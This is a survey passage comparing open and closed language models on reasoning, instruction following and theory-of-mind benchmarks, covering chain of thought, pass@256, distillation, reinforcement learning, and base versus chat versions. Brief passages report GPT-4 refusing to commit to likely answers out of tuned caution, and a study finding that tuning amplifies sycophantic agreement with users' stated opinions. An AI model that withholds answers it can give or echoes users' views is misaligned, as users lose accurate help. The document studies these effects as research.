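On harder problems, some small models still gain little from writing out their steps, as in 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, written steps raised LLaMA-2 7B's score only from 4.0% to 4.2%. Mistral 7B went from 6.1% to 12.4%, and Qwen 2 7B from 13.3% to 53.7%. LLaMA-2 7B is therefore past the chain-of-thought threshold for grade-school problems but not for competition problems, so the threshold depends on the problems as well as the model.

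Sprague and colleagues also grouped their datasets by the type of reasoning required. Their "soft reasoning" category covers problems in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as working out who committed a murder in a story. The entries below show how many points writing out the reasoning steps added.

| Type of task | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | Average of 14 models |
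|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.9 | 18.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 13.0 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 0.4 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Open and closed models benefit from step-by-step reasoning mostly on the same kinds of task. The same study's review of 110 earlier papers found the largest average gains in symbolic reasoning, mathematics and logic. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. An open model that gains nothing from written steps on common-sense questions is therefore behaving like GPT-4o, so this result is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

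LLaMA-2 7B's 13-point gain in symbolic reasoning is misleading. Much of it comes from a set of logic questions with three possible answers, on which the model scored 8.3% when answering directly. Guessing would score about 33%, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, written steps lowered its score slightly, from 31.9% to 29.8%, while GPT-4o's rose from 64.5% to 84.6%. Benefiting from written steps on that benchmark still seems to require a stronger model than LLaMA-2 7B.

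The StrategyQA threshold is hard to test. Writing out reasoning steps raised Mistral 7B's score by 10 points when the prompt had no solved examples, but lowered it by about one point when it did. Without examples, writing out steps also lowered GPT-4o's score by a point. If the best models barely benefit, there is no clear ability whose threshold can be compared.

The evidence is clearer for reasoning in several languages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models (2024)* reports that Llama 3 8B scored 68.9% on MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, compared with 29.9% for Mistral 7B and 51.4% for the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Small open models can therefore do this task with far fewer than the 62B parameters reported for PaLM. But the two open models differ by 39 points despite being nearly the same size, and the scores don't show how each model would do without written steps.

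Sprague and colleagues tested only chat models, which developers now train extensively on worked solutions. The results show what a small model can do after such training. The base LLaMA-2 scores are better evidence about pretraining.

### Solving a problem once and solving it reliably

A model that usually fails a problem may occasionally solve it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, measured how often this happens with LLaMA-2 7B. They fine-tuned the model on about 7,500 problems, then had it generate 256 answers to each test question, with some randomness in the choice of words.

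| Measure | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once in 256 tries | 97.7 | 72.0 |
| Average share of the 256 answers that were right | 48.2 | 7.9 |

The first measure is called pass@256. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 256 tries, even a small p is enough:

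| Chance of success per try | Chance of at least one success in 256 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | over 99.9% |

A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem would score about 1% on an ordinary test and 92% on pass@256, which counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct. The same model would seem to lack the ability on the first measure and to have nearly mastered it on the second. Models can therefore begin to solve a problem occasionally at a much smaller scale than they need to solve it reliably.

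Li and colleagues conclude that LLaMA-2 7B already has strong mathematical ability and that its main problem is instability. They point out that its pass@256 scores exceed GPT-4's reported 92.0% on GSM8K and 42.5% on MATH. The comparison favors LLaMA-2, which had 256 tries at each problem. Someone also has to know the right answer to pick it out of the 256, and a user with a new problem usually doesn't know it.

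Some of the successes may be luck, because the tests check only the final answer, and many answers are small whole numbers that a faulty solution could reach by accident. If the model had a 1% chance of reaching the right answer this way on each try, it would do so at least once in 256 tries about 92% of the time. Pass@256 is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many problems the model can solve by reasoning.

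The fine-tuning also complicates the claim about the base model. Li and colleagues assume that fine-tuning doesn't add ability, but single-try accuracy rose from 26.7% after fine-tuning on 940 GSM8K problems to 50.2% after fine-tuning on 7,500. Their best evidence for the assumption is that more training data greatly improved single-try accuracy but changed pass@256 only slightly. With 960,000 synthetic problems, LLaMA-2 7B reached a single-try accuracy of 82.6% on GSM8K.

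They explain the improvement by supposing that a solution is right only if every step is right. For a problem with s steps,

accuracy = (accuracy per step)^s

They estimated the accuracy per step from the GSM8K results. The last two columns apply the formula to problems of four and eight steps.

| Fine-tuning problems | Estimated accuracy per step (%) | Four steps (%) | Eight steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
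| 7,500 | 78.9 | 39 | 15 |
| 120,000 | 89.7 | 65 | 42 |
| 960,000 | 94.2 | 79 | 62 |

This is the same compounding that makes exact-match scores in arithmetic rise suddenly. The formula isn't exact, because the model did worse on the longest problems than its results on shorter ones would suggest. Li and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few long solutions, and accuracy on harder problems improved when they increased the share of long solutions.

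A model that is reliable on one kind of problem also may not be reliable on others. A LLaMA-2 70B model fine-tuned on 480,000 GSM8K-style problems scored 22% on a Hungarian school-leaving mathematics exam. A version trained on an equal mixture of GSM8K-style and MATH-style problems scored 65%, close to GPT-4's 68%.

These results suggest that models below the 2022 threshold may have had some ability that a single answer per problem didn't reveal. They don't show how much GPT-3 6.7B or PaLM 8B had, because Li and colleagues sampled only LLaMA-2 models, which Meta trained on far more text.

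### Teaching small models with a larger model's reasoning

Li and colleagues used a closed model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write both the synthetic problems and their step-by-step solutions. Training a small model on a stronger model's outputs is a form of distillation, and it became much more effective once the stronger model was a reasoning model. Berti and colleagues describe reasoning models as models that are trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining and use more computation when answering.

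*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such model, R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek used R1 to generate most of about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them without further reinforcement learning. The table shows single-try scores on AIME 2024, a difficult competition for American school students, and on 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
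|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 |

A 1.5B model that writes long solutions can beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics. In 2022, researchers saw chain of thought help with GSM8K only in much larger models. Larger Qwen models still do better, but this kind of reasoning now becomes useful with far fewer parameters.

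The method worked well across model families. The distilled Llama 8B model came within about five points of the distilled Qwen 7B model on both tests, even though the Qwen model started from a version that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. R1's solutions probably gave the Llama model much of what its pretraining had not. This fits Wang and Heckel's finding that models trained on R1's outputs kept an advantage even after the researchers gave other models practice on the test task.

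DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on Qwen 32B. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, while a distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. Small models seem to learn step-by-step reasoning more easily from examples than by trial and error.

### When reinforcement learning works in only one family

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model writes many solutions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This works only if the model already writes some solutions that earn a reward, and open model families differ in how often their models do this.

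In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both models started with low scores. After training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' solutions: checking results, going back after a mistake, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed these habits before reinforcement learning, while Llama mostly didn't. To test whether the habits caused Qwen's better results, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that contained them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked about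 as well as correct ones, so Llama had not simply learned the answers.

Llama also caught up when the researchers continued its pretraining on mathematical text rewritten to contain more of these habits. This is unusually direct evidence that pretraining data can determine whether a model benefits from a later method. But the evidence comes from one game and two small models, so it doesn't show that the same four habits matter for all tasks and models.

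In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including some that carried no information about whether an answer was right, and measured its improvement on MATH-500.

| What the training rewarded | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
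| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve many more of these problems than its initial score suggested. Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model writing code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its solutions before training and in over 90% afterwards. Solutions with code were more often right, so training that made them more common also raised the score.

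The same uninformative rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which lacked a habit common and useful enough for the training to amplify by accident. Leaked test questions may also have contributed to Qwen's gains, because the MATH problems had been public since 2021 and a model that had seen them might need only a little training to recall the answers. Wang and Heckel's large gain from training on a single problem also involved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so it may not carry over to other families either.

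These experiments make it likely that the 2022 threshold depended heavily on how developers trained models at the time. GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM needed tens of billions of parameters or more before writing out reasoning steps improved their GSM8K results. Later 7B models got the same benefit after training on more text, and then much larger benefits when the training data included worked solutions. No one has retrained the same small model and changed only the data, from a 2020 mixture to a modern one, so the separate contributions of more text, better text and fine-tuning are unknown.

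The differences between Qwen and Llama also mean that knowing a model is open is not enough to predict its reasoning ability. A training method that works on Qwen may not work on other small models, so researchers need to repeat the experiment on Llama or OLMo before generalizing.

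## Base and chat versions of the same open model

Most of the small models that now reason well are chat models, so their scores reflect both pretraining and later tuning. Separating the two effects requires comparing the base and chat versions of the same model, which Meta published for LLaMA-2 and Mistral AI published for Mistral 7B. The best-known GPT results come from ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose base versions OpenAI has not released to the public. A gap between GPT-4 and an open base model therefore reflects tuning as well as scale, which also complicates comparisons on theory-of-mind tests.

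The paired comparisons show that tuning a 7B model mostly teaches it how to respond, and that a few examples in the prompt can replace much of this tuning. Prompting works less well for longer conversations and mathematics.

### The instruction-tuning threshold

In 2021, instruction tuning seemed to work only on large models. For *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned LaMDA models of five sizes on about 40 tasks phrased as instructions, then tested them on types of task left out of the training, such as factual questions and common-sense reasoning. Tuning improved the 68B and 137B models but made the 8B, 2B and 422M models worse. The researchers suggested that learning the 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a larger model has enough left to learn to follow instructions in general. They called the tuned 137B model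 FLAN.

In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues put the threshold for instruction tuning at 68B parameters, or 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs. The next smaller model had 8B parameters and used about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the threshold could lie anywhere within a 19-fold range of compute.

A month after FLAN, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reported an exception in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They tuned Google's open T5 model in a similar way and called the result T0. With 11B parameters, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 175B on 9 of 11 datasets from task types left out of its tuning. The tuning improved even a 3B version.

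"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" gives two possible reasons why T0's results differ from FLAN's. T0 was built on T5, which first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, and this may prepare a model for fine-tuning better than predicting the next token does. T0's instructions were also more varied than FLAN's. In addition, T5 has a separate component for reading the input, which LaMDA, GPT-3 and LLaMA lack. T0's results therefore disprove a general threshold of 68B parameters, but they don't show that a small model built like GPT-3 would benefit from instruction tuning.

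The 7B chat models of 2023 are better evidence on that point. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate answers to 800 varied requests on a scale of 1 to 5. Base LLaMA-2 7B, prompted with a simple template, scored 3.05 for helpfulness, while Meta's chat version scored 4.10. Vicuna 7B, which an outside group tuned from the same base model, scored 4.43.

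The parameter threshold therefore doesn't hold for following everyday instructions. A compute threshold might hold, because training LLaMA-2 7B took twelve times as much compute as training the 8B LaMDA model, but less than training the 68B one. The tests also differ, since the FLAN test measured accuracy on types of task excluded from tuning, while everyday requests resemble the data developers use to tune chat models.

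Tuning can still harm open models. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which one set of instruction data lowered LLaMA 13B's MMLU score from 42.5% to 30.3%, and another lowered its BIG-Bench Hard score from 36.9% to 2.8%. The choice of tuning data therefore matters as well as size.

### Prompting a base model instead of tuning it

If tuning mainly teaches a model how to respond, a good prompt should have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens with general instructions for an assistant and three example requests with polished answers. They gave it to base models and compared the results with the developers' chat versions on 1,000 requests, 200 of them designed to provoke harmful answers. Each score below is an average across helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety.

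| Model | Base, simple template | Base, three examples | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Given three examples, two of the base models scored higher than their chat versions. The LLaMA-2 7B base model scored slightly lower than its chat version, almost entirely because of its lower safety score (4.29 against 5.00), though it was slightly more helpful.

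These ratings are a poor measure of ability, though, because they are averaged over mostly ordinary requests. GPT-4 scored 4.80, only 0.17 more than the prompted Mistral 7B, but the same study found the open models clearly weaker than OpenAI's at mathematics and coding.

Lin and colleagues also had LLaMA-2 7B's chat version write answers, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the request and the answer so far. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", or parts of refusals and safety warnings.

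"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" reports that about 92% of the tokens in a chat model's answers are among the base model's top three choices. It presents this as strong support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning teaches it a style. But the test makes the base model's task easier by supplying the chat model's answer up to each point. A 200-token answer would still contain about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three, and one of them could be essential to a correct solution.

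The same caution applies to reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) concludes from a token-level comparison that reasoning may be less superficial than style. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' method to two kinds of training for mathematics and reasoning, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples. Both were effective, but reinforcement learning changed far fewer tokens. A small change in token choices can therefore produce a real improvement in results.

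In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the three-example prompt on more models. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a request and a follow-up, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. They also had access to a base version of GPT-4 through OpenAI's programme for researchers.

| Model | First answer: prompted base | First answer: chat | Follow-up: prompted base | Follow-up: chat |
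|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Only two base models, LLaMA-2 70B and the first Mistral 7B, scored higher than their chat versions on the first answer, and Lin and colleagues had tested both. Every chat version did better than its base model on the follow-up, partly because the prompt's examples show only single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each example, the follow-up score of the Llama 3.1 8B base model rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the chat version's 7.73.

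The GPT-4 row makes it possible to split a gap between GPT-4 and an open base model into two parts. On the first answer, GPT-4 leads the prompted LLaMA-2 70B by 1.35 points:

8.96 − 7.61 = (8.96 − 7.96) + (7.96 − 7.61) = 1.00 + 0.35

By this estimate, about three quarters of the gap comes from tuning and one quarter from the base model. For LLaMA-2 7B, the base model accounts for 2.21 points of the 3.21-point gap. The split is rough because the prompt may suit some models better than others. On the follow-up, the base version of GPT-4 scored below LLaMA-2 70B, which is hard to explain by ability alone.

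How researchers pick tokens from the model's probabilities also affects the scores. When Zhao and colleagues always took the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition, the base Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer without any examples. The three examples raised this only to 7.00. Some of the apparent benefit of the prompt in Lin and colleagues' study may therefore have come from these settings.

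### Copying ChatGPT's answers

In early 2023, several groups tuned LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by tuning GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on up to 150 million tokens of such data. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

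However, training on general ChatGPT conversations did not improve scores on the benchmarks MMLU, HumanEval or Natural Questions (a test of factual knowledge), and some scores fell. The researchers also tried training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers that resembled those in Natural Questions.

| Natural Questions score (%) | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
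| Tuned on general conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Tuned on similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31%. The models had mostly copied its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before tuning and 81% afterwards, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

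It isn't clear whether training on the 6,000 targeted examples added any factual knowledge. The test gives credit only for an exact match, so practice at giving short answers could raise the score on its own. Similarly, a chatty style could explain some of the drop after training on general conversations. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that better base models would help open developers more than further imitation data.

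That conclusion is now too pessimistic for reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that models trained on a stronger model's reasoning have matched and sometimes surpassed that model. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen and Llama models, for example, learned mainly from R1's outputs and started from stronger base models than LLaMA. Their success fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that imitation works much better when the training examples resemble the task.

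The older weakness can still appear in very small models. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares students with under a billion parameters that learned from two different 8B teachers to summarise articles. The reasoning teacher's student scored 76.2 on checks of how well the summaries reflected the article, and the other scored 57.0. The advantage came mainly from more specific takeaways. On faithfulness to the article, the reasoning teacher's student scored 73.1 and the other 77.8, a difference that was not statistically significant.

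### What tuning changes

Tuning can help a model understand a request, give its answer in a form that a test can score, or do something it could not do before. All three can raise a benchmark score, but only the third is a new ability.

Misunderstanding of the prompt is the easiest to detect, because changing the prompt is enough to fix it. Base models may repeat a question or invent further ones instead of answering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used plain text prompts for the base version of Qwen3 1.7B, because the model produced gibberish when the prompt contained the special markers that chat models use. In an example from Lin and colleagues, LLaMA-2 7B's chat version correctly names the Chihuahua in answer to a question about dogs. The base model already contained this fact and needed only a cue to start answering, since it could continue with the right answer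 once it had the opening words "Thank you for asking! The".

To detect problems of form, researchers can mark the same answers in another way. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared base and chat versions of open models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On 500 competition problems, the result for Qwen3 14B depended heavily on the program that did the marking:

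| Marking program | Base (%) | Chat (%) | Base model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.8 | 78.0 | 10.8 |
| Math-Verify | 85.2 | 84.4 | 0.8 |

The standard program's strict rules for mathematical notation made the chat version look much worse. Small remaining differences between the two versions mean little, because Munjal and colleagues generated the base and chat models' attempts differently.

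The form of the question can matter just as much. T0 scored 33.65% on HellaSwag with instructions and 57.93% without them. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so a difference in ability can't explain the 24-point gap.

A new ability is harder to establish, because researchers first have to rule out that a better prompt or a little training would bring it out of the base model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this into a measurement. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ, they define

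C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters, all in compressed form. If a short program is enough, the base model already had most of what the task requires. Nobody can calculate the true minimum program length, so the researchers tried many methods and kept the shortest programs they found.

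Without adaptation, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. Adapting OLMo 3 32B with a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised its score to 72.2%. A program that small holds far too little information to teach a model arithmetic and English, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining.

With full post-training (all the training after pretraining), SmolLM3 3B reached 82.8% at best, compared with 58.4% for the best adaptation of its base model. Some of the adaptations included training on thousands of similar problems, so the 24-point gap is fairly good evidence of new ability. It isn't conclusive, because a better adaptation may exist and the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

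Learning speed also helps to distinguish learning a format from gaining an ability. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned the answer format from as few as 100 examples, while their reasoning kept improving with more data. If tuning taught only a format, reasoning scores should have levelled off at about the same point.

The evidence mostly suggests that factual knowledge comes from pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the internals of a base model and its tuned version on MMLU questions. Tuning left the parts that retrieve answers almost unchanged, but it more than doubled the effect of the strongest parts that carry a user's stated opinion. This agrees with the flat MMLU scores in Gudibande and colleagues' experiments, and with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues'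 finding that equal practice almost removed the MMLU gap between older and newer models.

Some open families allow an even closer comparison, because their developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so researchers can check which stage produced an improvement. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses such checkpoints from OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus. The OLMo 3 7B checkpoints include a version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning on example answers. With GPT-4, researchers need OpenAI to grant access even to compare the base and chat versions.

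## Theory-of-mind and other behavioural tests on GPT and open models

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Kosinski (2023) suggested in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that the GPT models had gained it as a by-product of learning language. Open models also pass the simplest test of it, but LLaMA-2 and Mistral do worse than GPT-4 on most of the harder ones. Nearly all the models compared are chat models, so these gaps may reflect tuning as well as scale. In one comparison, LLaMA-2 beat both GPT-4 and people on a test that happened to reward a bias.

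### The false-belief task

Most of the studies use the false-belief task. In a classic version, Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to her own basket. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. The right answer is the box, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved it. Answering correctly requires keeping Sally's belief separate from where the ball really is.

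Kosinski gave 40 tasks of this kind to several models. Those published before 2020 solved almost none, the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a stricter test. Each task had eight scenarios, including controls in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and older models solved none.

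All-or-nothing marking makes the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 look larger, as it does in arithmetic. If a model had the same independent chance of solving each scenario, that chance would have to be about 82% to solve 20% of the tasks and about 96.5% to solve 75%. These figures are rough because real errors probably cluster in particular tasks, but GPT-3.5 may still have been much closer to GPT-4 than their task scores suggest.

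Ullman (2023, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*) objected that small changes to the stories reverse the results. In one standard task, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should expect it to contain chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the person can see the popcorn and should not be misled by the label. GPT-3.5 passed the original version but often failed on changes like this one, which suggests that it was relying on the familiar version of the story.

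The objection depends on people coping easily with the changes. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested similar changes on 757 people and on GPT models. The GPT models did badly, but the people also failed on half of the changes. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models and people who failed were following the familiar script or had overlooked a physical fact, such as that a transparent container shows what is inside. Overlooking such a fact would not be a mistake in reasoning about minds.

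Kosinski's results provide little evidence about open model families because, according to *LLMs Can Get Inside Your Head*, the only model he tested outside OpenAI's GPT series was BLOOM. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT models also dominate the wider literature, though 25 of the papers it covers analysed open models.

### GPT and LLaMA-2 on the same five tests

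Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 70B Chat. They gave each model each of five tests in 15 separate chats. About 50 people also took each test, and 1,907 people took part in total, including the follow-up experiments. Four of the tests were already public, so the researchers wrote extra items for them in case the originals were in the models' training data.

The table shows how each model did relative to people.

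| Test | What it requires | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Predicting where someone will look for a moved object | Same, near perfect | Same, near perfect | Same, near perfect |
| Irony | Recognising that a speaker means the opposite | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Working out what an indirect remark asks for | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | Explaining lies, bluffs and misunderstandings | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
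| Faux pas | Recognising that a speaker caused offence unknowingly | Worse | Much worse | Better |

LLaMA-2 was behind GPT-4 on three of the four tests other than false belief. It appears to match GPT-4 on false belief, but every model passed that test, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 also made different kinds of errors on the irony test. GPT-3.5 judged every sincere remark correctly but missed some ironic ones. LLaMA-2 made mistakes on both, so it was poor at telling irony from sincerity.

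### Why LLaMA-2 did better than people on faux pas

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer is no, as it is for every story in this test.

On the faux pas test, LLaMA-2 got every item right in 14 of its 15 sessions. GPT-4 understood that the listener would be hurt, but when asked whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful, it usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. The GPT models almost never claimed that the speaker did know (2 of 349 responses).

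Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's failure:

- It couldn't work out what the speaker knew.
- It could think of several explanations but not tell which was likeliest.
- It knew which was likeliest but wouldn't commit itself.

To test the explanations, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, which supports the third explanation. The researchers suspect that the caution comes from OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from making things up. If so, GPT-4's low score was a side effect of tuning.

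The new question had the same weakness as the old one, since a model that always answered "didn't know" would still get full marks. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. Years later, at a reunion, he meets his former classmate Amanda. She says one of three things:

- She hopes that an awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming, which suggests that she doesn't recognise Michael.
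- She asks where the bar is, which suggests nothing either way.
- She asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she does recognise him.

People and both GPT models changed their answers to fit the ending. LLaMA-2 answered "didn't know" more often for the first ending than for the second, so it was using some of the information. But its answers to the second and third endings didn't differ significantly.

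The researchers also recorded how often each model, and the people, thought that someone in the story had said something they shouldn't have:

| Ending | People (%) | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) | LLaMA-2 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral | 19 | 15 | 71 | 100 |
| Speaker knows | 30 | 28 | 88 | 100 |

LLaMA-2 found an offensive remark in every story, even when a character only asked for the bar. Its near-perfect score on the original test was therefore due in large part to a tendency to assume offence and ignorance. GPT-4 had scored below people on that test but gave the most human-like answers here, so the original scores alone ranked the two models in the wrong order.

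### Smaller models and base models

Strachan and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 7B and 13B Chat, which could in principle have shown the model size at which these abilities appear. Both models often gave unscorable answers, such as repeating the question. The researchers generated replacements, but the problem was so common that they doubted the data, so they left both models out of the main comparison and reported the results in a supplement. The 70B model rarely gave such answers.

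This difference between LLaMA-2 model sizes is mainly in whether they give a usable answer. When a model repeats the question, we can't tell whether it can track Sally's belief. The LLaMA-2 results therefore don't establish a parameter or compute threshold for theory of mind.

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared four base models and seven instruction-tuned models with 73 children aged 7 to 10. They used the Sally-Anne test, the strange stories and a set of true-or-false questions about beliefs inside beliefs, such as what Helen thought Sam believed about her. They also rewrote the first two tests, from changes of names and objects to completely new stories.

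No base model reached the children's level when scores were averaged over the three tests. This was true of the closed GPT-3 175B as well as the open LLaMA 30B, BLOOM 176B and Falcon 7B. Only larger instruction-tuned models approached or exceeded that level, and GPT-4 scored well above the others.

The tuned models are less useful for comparing open and closed models because the gap between them could come entirely from size. The two open ones, Falcon 7B Instruct and Google's Flan-T5, had 7 and 11 billion parameters. The closed ones were probably all far larger, though OpenAI and Google had not published most of the sizes. Flan-T5 still outperformed two versions of Google's much larger PaLM 2 on the harder strange stories.

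The children's scores are also an odd baseline. The younger group averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the basic Sally-Anne test, probably because they had to read the stories on a screen, type their answers and explain them. LLaMA 30B, BLOOM and the GPT-3 base model all scored higher, but the researchers turned the questions into sentences for the base models to complete and gave them the correct answer before asking for an explanation.

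Wording mattered for the tuned models too. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 did poorly on the Sally-Anne test, although Kosinski had reported good results for GPT-3. Van Duijn and colleagues think the results differ because Kosinski had the model complete sentences, while they asked it open questions.

New stories also lowered scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher than the children on second-order questions, about what one character thinks another believes, but well below them when the story was completely new. On the strange stories, rewriting hardly changed the scores of the larger tuned models but lowered those of Flan-T5 and Falcon 7B Instruct. An open model and a closed one could therefore score similarly on a published test but quite differently on a new one.

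### Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen on a broader test

For *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 new multiple-choice questions in Chinese, translated them into English and tested ten chat models on them. The questions cover 31 abilities, including recognising hidden emotions, white lies and false beliefs. The scores below are averages across abilities, with the models answering directly.

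| Model | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B Chat | 45.7 | 40.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.3 | 45.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 50.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 14B Chat | 54.8 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 74.8 | 72.6 |
| People (Chinese only) | – | 86.1 |

Mistral 7B beat LLaMA-2 13B Chat by more than five points in both languages, despite having about half the parameters. As on MMLU, parameter count is a poor predictor of performance across model families. Qwen 14B Chat came close to GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was far ahead of every open model in the study.

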